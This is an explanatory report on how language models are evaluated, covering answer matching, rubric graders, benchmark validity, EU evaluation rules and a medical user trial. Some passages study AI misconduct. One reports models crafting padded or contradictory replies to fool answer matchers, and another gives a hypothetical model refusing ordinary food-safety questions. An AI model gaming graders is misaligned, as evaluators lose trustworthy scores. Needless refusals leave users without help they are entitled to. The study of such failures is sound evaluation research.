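The 0.97 and the 0.26 measure somewhat different things, because the matcher graded the same responses as the program, whereas multiple choice made the model answer again in another format. Even without options, a second attempt would sometimes differ from the first. The 0.97 shows that a very small model can compare a mathematical answer with a reference, and the 0.26 shows that success with options is a poor guide to whether this model could solve the same problem without them.

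In most subjects no program can check a free-form answer, so two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand, using web searches and calculators. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond questions. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had a single correct answer. They based their results on the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both thought met these conditions.

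On both tests, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer agreed with the humans less, and multiple-choice results agreed least. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were made by marking wrong answers as correct.

The two researchers couldn't be experts in every field, so they too graded by comparing each response with the recorded answer. Their results are good evidence that a matcher can replace a person grading from an answer key. If the key is wrong, though, both the person and the matcher will mark a correct answer as wrong.

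Removing the options also changed the rankings of the 17 models tested. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while some open-weight models, such as R1 Distill Llama 70B, fell. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been tuned for conversation. On the filtered GPQA Diamond questions, the best model scored only 60%. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but an evaluator choosing between products today could still find that removing the options changes their ranking.

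### When answer matching works

Answer matching needs a reference answer that covers every correct response. It works for "How long was the rice above 41°F?" but not for "Write a notice for the kitchen staff", which has too many good answers to list. If a question has only a few distinct correct answers, the question writer can list them all as references.

A free-answer question also has to make sense without options, and many multiple-choice questions don't. "Which of the following is safest?" can't be answered without the list. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they filtered out such cases. On MMLU-Pro, law, history and psychology lost the most, which left the test weighted towards science and engineering. A free-answer version of an old benchmark may therefore test a different mix of subjects as well as a different task.

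Finally, the matcher has to be accurate and hard to trick. A model unsure about the rice might write "Throw it away, or reheat it thoroughly", and a poor matcher could accept this because the first half is correct. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models write padded replies, vague replies with several answers, and replies that started with the correct answer and later contradicted it. These tricks mostly lowered scores. The choice of matcher mattered more. Gemma-2-2B accepted every answer in some groups of GPQA Diamond questions, while the other matchers were much stricter.

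Khatore and colleagues conclude that a matcher is harder to fool if it can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" than if it can give partial credit. Their success rates exaggerate the difference, because a trick had to turn a fail into a pass to count as a success against the first kind of matcher, while any rise in score counted against the second. The researchers also used the same fixed prompts for every question, and a developer who trained a model against a particular matcher could find much better tricks.

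In the comparison by Chandak and colleagues, answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options. The models tended to solve the problem first, and if their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

### The same calculations with and without options

Calculation problems give a cleaner comparison because a program can check a number without a second model. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 670 atmospheric science problems from an existing benchmark. The problems came from 67 templates, each filled with ten sets of numbers. In one version the model chose one of four options by letter, and in the other it saw no options and had to write a short program, which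 the researchers ran to get the answer.

A gap between the two versions could have causes other than the options, so Ran and colleagues checked for several. They regraded the computed answers with a tolerance of 20% instead of 5%, in case the original grading was too strict, and applied the standard correction for lucky guesses to the multiple-choice scores. The table includes both adjustments.

| Model | With options, corrected for guessing | Computed, within 20% | Gap in points |
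|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (with reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (with reasoning) | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by more than ten points with options and lost to it by seven without them.

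Errors in the answer key were another possible cause of the gap. An audit found faults in 19 of the 67 templates. Removing those templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, probably because a model can still pick the option nearest to a faulty key. A gap of 12 to 27 points remained.

Writing a program might also have made the task harder. On a separate set of 436 textbook problems, the scores of models that could code differed by about three points at most between writing a program and working in prose. For the weakest models, Ran and colleagues treat the measured gap as an upper limit on the effect of the answer options.

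The models' replies show how the options helped. A model whose program gave a badly wrong number often reached the same number in the multiple-choice version, then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result wasn't on the list. The refrigerator test has the same weakness. If the options for the rice are 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, a model that misreads the log and gets 7.5 will still choose 8.

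Even the remaining gap could overstate the effect of offering options, for two reasons. On problems with several parts, the program had to get every part right, while choosing the correct letter earned full credit. Some templates may also have been unclear without their options, even after the audit. Qwen-2.5-72B computed 19.3% of these problems correctly to within 5%, compared with 41.1% of the textbook problems, which the researchers had checked for ambiguity. The textbook problems may be easier, but unclear wording could account for part of the difference.

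### Training on one format

Training a model on multiple-choice questions can raise its scores without much change in what it can do elsewhere. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 11,842 questions from six benchmarks into four versions each: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. They wrote each version in three ways, and a model passed a version if it answered at least two of the three correctly.

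| GLM4-9B, a small open-weight model | Passed multiple choice | Passed open version | Passed all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| After training on multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| After training on all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by more than five points and did not change the open score. The mixed training used about twice as much material, but a smaller mixture, the same size as the multiple-choice training, also raised the open score, to about 31%. The variety of formats therefore seems to have mattered, rather than the amount of practice.

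Liu and colleagues also report that the share of questions passed in at least one format rose from 77% to 92% with the full mixture. This figure is less informative because random guessing passes the true-or-false version half the time. A larger model, GLM4-32B, passed all four versions of 26.0% of the questions before this training, so the inconsistency shrinks with size. The strongest models of late 2026 may well show less of it.

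### Long-form tasks

Someone planning a laboratory experiment needs pages of instructions, and no reference answer can cover every good plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed long-form tasks to test this kind of help. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, illustrates the method with a request for a plan to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen.

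Experts write a rubric for each task that lists the requirements for each score from 0 to 10. Each score includes all the requirements of the lower scores and adds more. A grading model works upwards and stops at the first score whose requirements the plan doesn't meet. A plan that scores at least 5 counts as feasible, meaning that it has no fundamental gap. Because one early omission can give an otherwise excellent plan a low score, the grader also gives separate points for every requirement met. It grades each plan ten times, and AISI reports the median.

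AISI tested models from autumn 2024. The grading model judged 86% of the petunia plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the plans that had passed, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Often the reason was that the plan used a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), which the grading model had accepted although the rubric required the plan to name a specific one.

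This is a serious warning, but it doesn't give the grader's error rate. Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many of the lowered scores fell below 5. If all of them did, and the sample was typical of o1-preview's plans, only about a quarter of its plans were feasible (30% of 86%). The experts also checked only plans that had passed, so they couldn't find good plans that the grader had failed. Such plans probably exist, because the grader gives a low score to any valid method that the rubric doesn't mention.

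The experts may have been wrong to be so strict. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely, and suggest either dropping the requirement or stating explicitly that a generic vector is wrong. Repeating the grading ten times couldn't have revealed the problem, because if a grader is lenient about the same point every time, the median score will be lenient too.

AISI has kept using the method. Its *Science of Evaluations* page dates the original description to December 2024 and lists a statistical framework for assessing automatic graders from July 2025. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, two models grade each plan, and laboratory staff have confirmed that selected plans work. Laboratory confirmation is stronger evidence than a rubric score, but it covers only the selected plans. AISI still describes validating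 its graders as a "significant focus".

Others have had better results with automatic graders. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes a grader of laboratory instructions that matched human experts in preliminary checks, though it calls for a more rigorous study. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks about modifying published laboratory procedures, has the grader consider one criterion at a time, which should make it less likely to skip a requirement. Two grading models gave similar scores on these tasks.

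Agreement between grading models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap models gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones when they had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the graders agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer, so the result may not apply to plans that have no official answer. Two graders could also agree because they share the leniency that AISI's experts found.

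In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) compared a model's grades for short science answers with experts' grades. Agreement was strong when the model had only two grades to choose from and weakened as the number of grades grew. AISI's feasible-or-not threshold may therefore be more reliable than the exact score out of ten, provided the rubric is clear about what a feasible plan needs.

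### Which format to use

| Format | Main cost | Typical error | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options | Writing and checking distractors | Credits a model for an answer it couldn't have produced | Real choices between known alternatives |
| Answer matching | Making questions clear without options, and checking the matcher | Rejects a correct answer that is missing from the references | Short answers with one correct meaning |
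| Rubric | Experts' time on every task | Overlooks a missing requirement, or rejects a valid method | Plans, explanations and advice |

Rubrics take by far the most work to write. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes a benchmark of 750 biology tasks for which 173 scientists wrote 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Each task also went through at least two rounds of expert review. AISI found that little of the work of improving one rubric carried over to the next task. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to make automatic graders agree with human ones, but that no such grader yet withstands deliberate manipulation.

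The refrigerator test could use all three formats. A program can check the number of hours directly, so that question needs neither options nor a matcher. "Does the four-hour rule cover this food?" has only two answers however the author asks it. "What should the staff do with it?" suits answer matching, because the manager will ask it without options and the rule gives one answer. A question about which fact is missing also suits answer matching, if the author lists every fact that would settle the case.

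The question about a cook's reason for keeping the food is harder to assign to either format. A model could correctly answer that the reason is bad without being able to explain why. Balepur and colleagues suggest asking for both a choice and an explanation. A program could then mark the choice, and the explanation would need only a short rubric. A full reply to a worried manager, with instructions for each shelf, would need a longer one.

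It may still be worth keeping a multiple-choice version of the questions that a matcher grades. Chandak and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, because persuasive wording can't affect the score from a program that compares letters. If a model scores very well with the matcher but badly on the multiple-choice version, someone should read its answers.

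## From a score to a claim about broad capability

Someone who reads that a model scored 85% on the refrigerator test might conclude any of three things:

- The model does well on these 200 items.
- It would do well on other items like them.
- It is good at applying food-safety rules, or safety rules in general.

Each claim goes further than the one before and needs more evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. A model that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook. Concluding that it reasons as well as a human expert is a much bigger leap, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adapting to new situations. A test can be good evidence for the smaller claim even if it is too narrow to support the bigger one.

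### These items and others like them

The first two claims are about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

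The 85% score can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same item, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85%, because every run would produce the same 170 correct answers. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because the author could have written a different 200 items. If the model's answers vary from run to run, benchmark accuracy is uncertain too, but the evaluator can reduce that uncertainty by running the test several times. Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items.

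If a second model scores 88% every time, it is certainly better than the first at these 200 items, but its lead could come from the items the author happened to write. Keller and colleagues analysed the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

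Keller and colleagues also recommend a type of statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gives narrower margins of error if its additional assumptions hold. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average doesn't show. The AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but their success varied more from one question to another. A user could therefore learn which table problems to avoid, but would find mistakes in logic harder to predict.

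### How large the margin is

If all 200 refrigerator items were independent, the 95% margin of error for generalized accuracy would be

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points either way. But the items come in groups of five, and a model that misreads the temperature log will probably get the number of hours wrong and then the decision about the food. Suppose that the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.3 (an invented figure, which an evaluator would estimate from the data). With *m* items per scenario and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

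1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, to about 7.3 points. The 200 items provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones (200 / 2.2).

The same formula shows how the author could best spend more time on the test:

| Design | Items | Effective number of items | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, 5 questions each | 200 | 91 | 7.3 |
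| 40 scenarios, 10 questions each | 400 | 108 | 6.7 |
| 80 scenarios, 5 questions each | 400 | 182 | 5.2 |
| 200 scenarios, 1 question each | 200 | 200 | 4.9 |

Describing twice as many breakdowns helps far more than asking twice as many questions about the same ones, which hardly helps. The author may still want five questions per scenario to see where the model went wrong.

The margin also holds only if the five difficulties in the content table are equally common. For the restaurant chain with old equipment, the estimate drops to about 79%, and the margin would have to be recalculated with the new weights.

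A margin of this kind doesn't cover situations the author never thought of. The formula treats the items as random draws from a larger collection, but nobody has a list of all possible breakdowns to draw from. The author based the items on inspection reports and suggestions from shift managers, and perhaps none of these included a refrigerator that fails and recovers several times in one night, repeatedly warming and cooling the food. With 20,000 independent items written in the same way, the margin would shrink to half a point, but the test would still omit this case. The margin shows how much the score might change if the same people wrote the test again with the same blind spots. To find the missing situations, the author has to look at new sources, such as repair records.

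### Kinds of validity

The third claim is about a construct, in this case the ability to apply food-safety rules. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the evidence for construct validity is indirect and comes in several kinds. Researchers disagree about terminology. Some treat all these kinds as parts of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues reserve the term for three of them: structural, convergent and discriminant validity. Their list, applied to the refrigerator test, looks like this:

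| Kind of validity | What an evaluator asks | Example for the refrigerator test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover everything relevant? | The test has no freezers or hot food, so it covers only part of food safety |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later results? | Do kitchens advised by higher-scoring models serve less spoiled food? |
| Concurrent | Do scores agree with an accepted measure taken under the same conditions? | Do inspectors who grade the models' advice rank them in the same order? |
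| Structural | Do the parts of the test fit together as the parts of the ability should? | Does a model that gets the hours and the food right usually make the right decision? |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Do models that do well here also do well on a test about keeping food hot? |
| Discriminant | Can the test tell this ability from others? | Or do the scores agree just as closely with an arithmetic test? |
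| External | Do results hold in other settings? | Does the model do as well when the log is a photograph? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Does a good score lead the chain to cut staff training? |

Convergent evidence can mislead without discriminant evidence. Suppose that, across 20 models, scores on the refrigerator test have a correlation of 0.8 with scores on both another food-safety test and an arithmetic test. The two food-safety tests may mostly measure whether a model can subtract one time from another.

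Several of these checks are impossible with total scores alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish the results for every item, which exam boards routinely collect for human tests. Readers could then find items on which models that do well on the rest of the test do no better than weak ones. Such an item may have a wrong answer key or measure something else.

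### A review of 445 benchmarks

Makers of benchmarks often skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed test of what language models can do. One expert per paper answered 21 questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims.

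| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some items to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

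Almost half of the definitions counted in the 78.2% were of something contested, such as "harmlessness", so that figure is less reassuring than it looks. 12.3% of the papers relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on them partly. Elsewhere in their paper, Bean and colleagues seem to treat 27.0% as the total, so the share of papers that relied on such datasets at least partly is either 27% or about 39%.

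Taking questions from a convenient source can make a benchmark's scores misleading. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its organizers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, the agreement beyond chance was only 0.52. The review also covers conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer benchmarks or companies' and governments' private tests. But even after a generous correction, most of these papers would still have no statistical test, so their readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

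### The argument for a broad claim

Suppose that a developer wants to go from 85% on the refrigerator test to "this model is good at applying safety rules". The argument needs five premises:

1. The model answered these items with the ability they were meant to test.
2. It would do about as well on new items written in the same way.
3. It would do about as well on other tests of applying safety rules.
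4. What those tests have in common is the ability to apply safety rules.
5. That ability carries over to tasks that no test has covered.

Wrong answer keys and shortcuts are the main threats to the first premise. An author can address them by auditing the keys and using matched pairs.

The second premise becomes doubtful once a test has been public for years, because developers keep whatever methods raise the score. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the best-studied case, ImageNet, a test in which software has to identify what a photograph shows. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new version by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and models did 11% to 14% worse on it. That drop is far larger than sampling error could explain in a test of that size.

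Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in scores to small differences in how the two sets of photographs were assembled. Years of tuning to the old test were probably not the cause, because newer models would then have dropped at least as much as older ones, and they dropped less. The ranking of the models stayed the same. A developer can therefore defend the second premise if it is about which model is better, but an exact score may change even when someone carefully tries to recreate the test.

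Much the same is true of the third premise, at least for images. Models ranked in almost the same order on other collections of photographs as on ImageNet, although their scores often fell sharply. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute performance. Rankings are enough for a researcher who wants to know which method works best, but a restaurant chain also needs to know how well a model performs, because the best of ten models may still give dangerous advice.

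Rankings of language models are also less stable than that. On the atmospheric science problems, removing the answer options reversed the order of two models. A developer who relies on the third premise should at least show that the ranking stays the same when the format changes.

### What the tests have in common

A skeptic can accept the first three premises but reject the fourth. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so the refrigerator test may only measure how good a model is overall.

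Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how the scores of many open models correlate across 19 varied tasks, from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and 0.11 for the least related pair. Much of the correlation came from model size, since models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) do better at almost everything. After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation was still 0.48.

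Psychologists explain such patterns with latent factor models, which treat scores on many tests as the result of a few hidden abilities plus error. When Kearns fitted an ordinary latent factor model to the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and that factor rose with model size. Kearns also fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its hidden abilities, which in turn influence its scores. The scores follow an S-shaped curve because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

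Kearns attributes this benefit to separating size from ability, but it seems to come mostly from the curve. A version with the curve and without the size term produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The three factors also still rise with size. So there is decent evidence that these tasks draw on more than one ability, but the study doesn't establish what those abilities are.

Naming an ability takes more than statistics. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should state how an ability relates to other abilities before they write a test for it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed such networks of relations, which they called "nomological networks," for psychology in 1955. In a widely used theory of human intelligence, for example, reasoning consists of narrower skills such as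 continuing a sequence of numbers. It should correlate with working memory, but only weakly with emotional intelligence. Researchers test each skill, then check whether the scores are related as the theory predicts.

For the refrigerator test, the developer might predict that models good at applying food-safety rules are also good at applying tax rules and reading tables, but that the link with writing dialogue is much weaker. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, so they make the claim testable. Without them, calling a model "good at applying safety rules" may only restate its score.

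Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. One requires the ability to exist inside the model and cause its scores, which is hard to demonstrate with current methods for studying model internals. The other is Michael Kane's view that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted. Freiesleben thinks this view offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means.

Critics of networks object that correlations can't show that an ability is real. Freiesleben replies that if a real ability causes the scores, it should also produce correlations, so their absence counts against a test even if their presence wouldn't prove the ability is real. When the predictions fail, either the test or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. The theory deserves some suspicion too, because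 it describes people, and abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in a language model.

If scores on unrelated tasks correlate at 0.5 or 0.6, as in Kearns's results, a developer will rarely find two abilities that are independent. It is more realistic to predict which correlations will be stronger than others and to test those predictions among models of similar size.

### Whether any test can stand for general ability

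The fifth premise matters most when developers claim general ability. Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no finite test can support such a claim. Every test is a limited list of tasks that people chose from an unlimited range, often because the data was available. Success shows that a model can do those tasks. A longer list covers more tasks, but it can't be a sample of everything, because nobody can say what "everything" contains. On this view, evaluators should test models for specific, stated purposes. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that overgeneralized results damage the credibility of evaluations.

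Researchers can measure whether scores carry over to new tasks. Raji and colleagues are right that a test can't guarantee success on tasks outside it. No conclusion from limited evidence is guaranteed, yet people still make good predictions about things they haven't observed.

Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and predicted the strongest models' scores on it. He estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 tasks and used the weaker models to work out how those abilities related to the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on model size alone, so abilities estimated from other tasks were useful. It is less clear that the structured model estimates them best. It beat an earlier method, whose average error was 1.47, on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a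 single task.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model will get a particular question right. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates, from 0 to 5 or more, how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on each scale depends on how quickly its success falls as the demand rises. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

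The team's *ADELE technical blog*, published after the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, explains that this approach defines the abilities in advance. Factor models like Kearns's instead extract abilities from the scores, so the factors may change when someone adds a new benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a number for how hard its answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that learned from the text of the questions. The table shows how often each program would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Tossing a coin would score 0.50, and so would using the model's average score, because that makes the same prediction for every question.

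| Questions to predict | From the demand levels | From the text, with a small language model | From the text, with average word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on demand levels worsened the least when the questions became unfamiliar. The program that used word meanings predicted well on familiar tasks but did slightly worse than a coin toss on new benchmarks, so good predictions within one collection of tests don't prove that a program can identify what makes a question hard.

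Success on one set of tests clearly helps predict success on others. But the best program, which scored 0.75, still put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the score dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The models are also old now, and Zhou and colleagues had few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest of them. The new tests were also benchmarks, made by researchers with similar habits, which is the problem that Raji and colleagues described.

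I would be wrong to stretch these results to the claim that a model is generally capable.

### What a low score shows

Once luck and shortcuts are ruled out, a correct answer is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer the question, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it can't. Zhou and colleagues found that the oldest models in their study often repeated the question instead of answering it, because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required a special output format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

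Long questions can also make a model look weaker than it is, much as exact-match scoring does on multiple-response items. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are correct.

Suppose a model scores 55% on the refrigerator test, and someone reads its replies and finds 110 correct answers, 20 wrong ones, 20 the program couldn't read and 50 refusals to give food-safety advice. The model was right on 110 of the 130 items it clearly answered, or 85%. It might have done worse on the other 70, so if it had clearly answered every item, it could have scored anywhere from 55% to 90%.

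Which figure to use depends on the purpose. For the restaurant chain, the relevant figure is 55%, because a refusal doesn't help a manager with a tray of warm rice. Someone assessing whether a model could help make a dangerous virus should pay more attention to the top of the range, since users may get around the refusals. A low score supports a claim of inability only after skilled people have tried giving the model better prompts, more time to reason and suitable tools, and the strength of the claim depends on how thoroughly they tried.

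### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in final form in July 2025, directly addresses this problem. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, those that could pose "systemic risks". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models whether or not they sign. CSET adds that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the act. However, the code's stated objectives, in the copy that Zacherl (2025) made available in *Code of Practice*, include a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

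Companies that sign must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Model evaluations are one of five elements required for each systemic risk. They must also gather information that doesn't depend on the model, work out how the risk could lead to harm, estimate how large the risk is, and monitor the model after release.

The evaluations in this assessment have to meet detailed standards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the standard for elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimize the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Their efforts should match what potential misusers could manage and reflect how people are likely to use the model. Suitable measures include better prompts, extra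 computing time, tools and further training. Companies must also give outside evaluators appropriate access, though the code doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Under Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluations during development don't have to meet the detailed standards that apply to a full assessment. Companies run these "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. The code gives automated evaluations as an example, and questions with fixed answers fit that description well. A company could run a multiple-choice virology test at each point and begin a deeper assessment if the score jumps. In the full assessment, a low score on the same test would be weak evidence of low capability if the company had tried only one standard prompt.

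## Whether test scores predict results with real users

A restaurant chain could test directly whether a model helps its managers by describing the same broken refrigerators to two groups of managers, giving only one group the model, and comparing what each group throws away. Researchers have run studies like this, called human uplift studies, in medicine and biology. Three that came out in 2026 seem to contradict one another. People with a model were no better than people without one at deciding what to do about symptoms, perhaps slightly better at laboratory work, and several times better at answering biology questions.

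### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to read medical scenarios and decide what they would do. The University of Oxford calls the trial the largest user study of language models that help the public with medical decisions (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

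The researchers drafted ten scenarios from British clinical guidelines. They chose common conditions whose symptoms a patient could describe in ordinary words, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a dangerous bleed around the brain. Three doctors then revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action:

1. Self-care at home
2. A routine appointment with a general practitioner
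3. Urgent primary care
4. A hospital emergency department
5. An ambulance

The doctors' unanimous choice became the answer key. Four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers combined the four lists, so a condition counted as relevant if even one doctor had named it. For every scenario, the combined list included the condition the researchers started from, which is good evidence that the texts were clear.

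This procedure sets a strict standard for the course of action and a lenient one for the conditions. It also makes the scenarios more clear-cut than real cases, because the doctors kept rewriting them until there was no doubt about what to do. The researchers did add some realistic extra details. For example, a scenario about a 20-year-old who gets a severe headache at the cinema includes his degree subject along with his symptoms, so the reader has to work out which details matter.

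The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of the five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered. They got credit for the conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list.

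The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In every group with a model, people named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If people with models named one about a third of the time, for example, the control group would have done so a little under half the time.

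The gap between models and their users in identifying conditions is less certain than it looks, because wrong suggestions were not penalized and listing more conditions gave more chances of a match. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had an advantage. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one. Models chose correctly 56% of the time and users about 43%, a much smaller gap. Even someone who always followed the models' advice would have been wrong nearly half the time.

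### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with people. People named one in their final answers about half as often as the models did in those conversations.

Much of the first drop happens because users leave out facts the model needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a conversation about gallstones in which the user didn't give details such as where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. Bean told reporters that users shouldn't be solely responsible for asking the perfect question, and that chatbots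 should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

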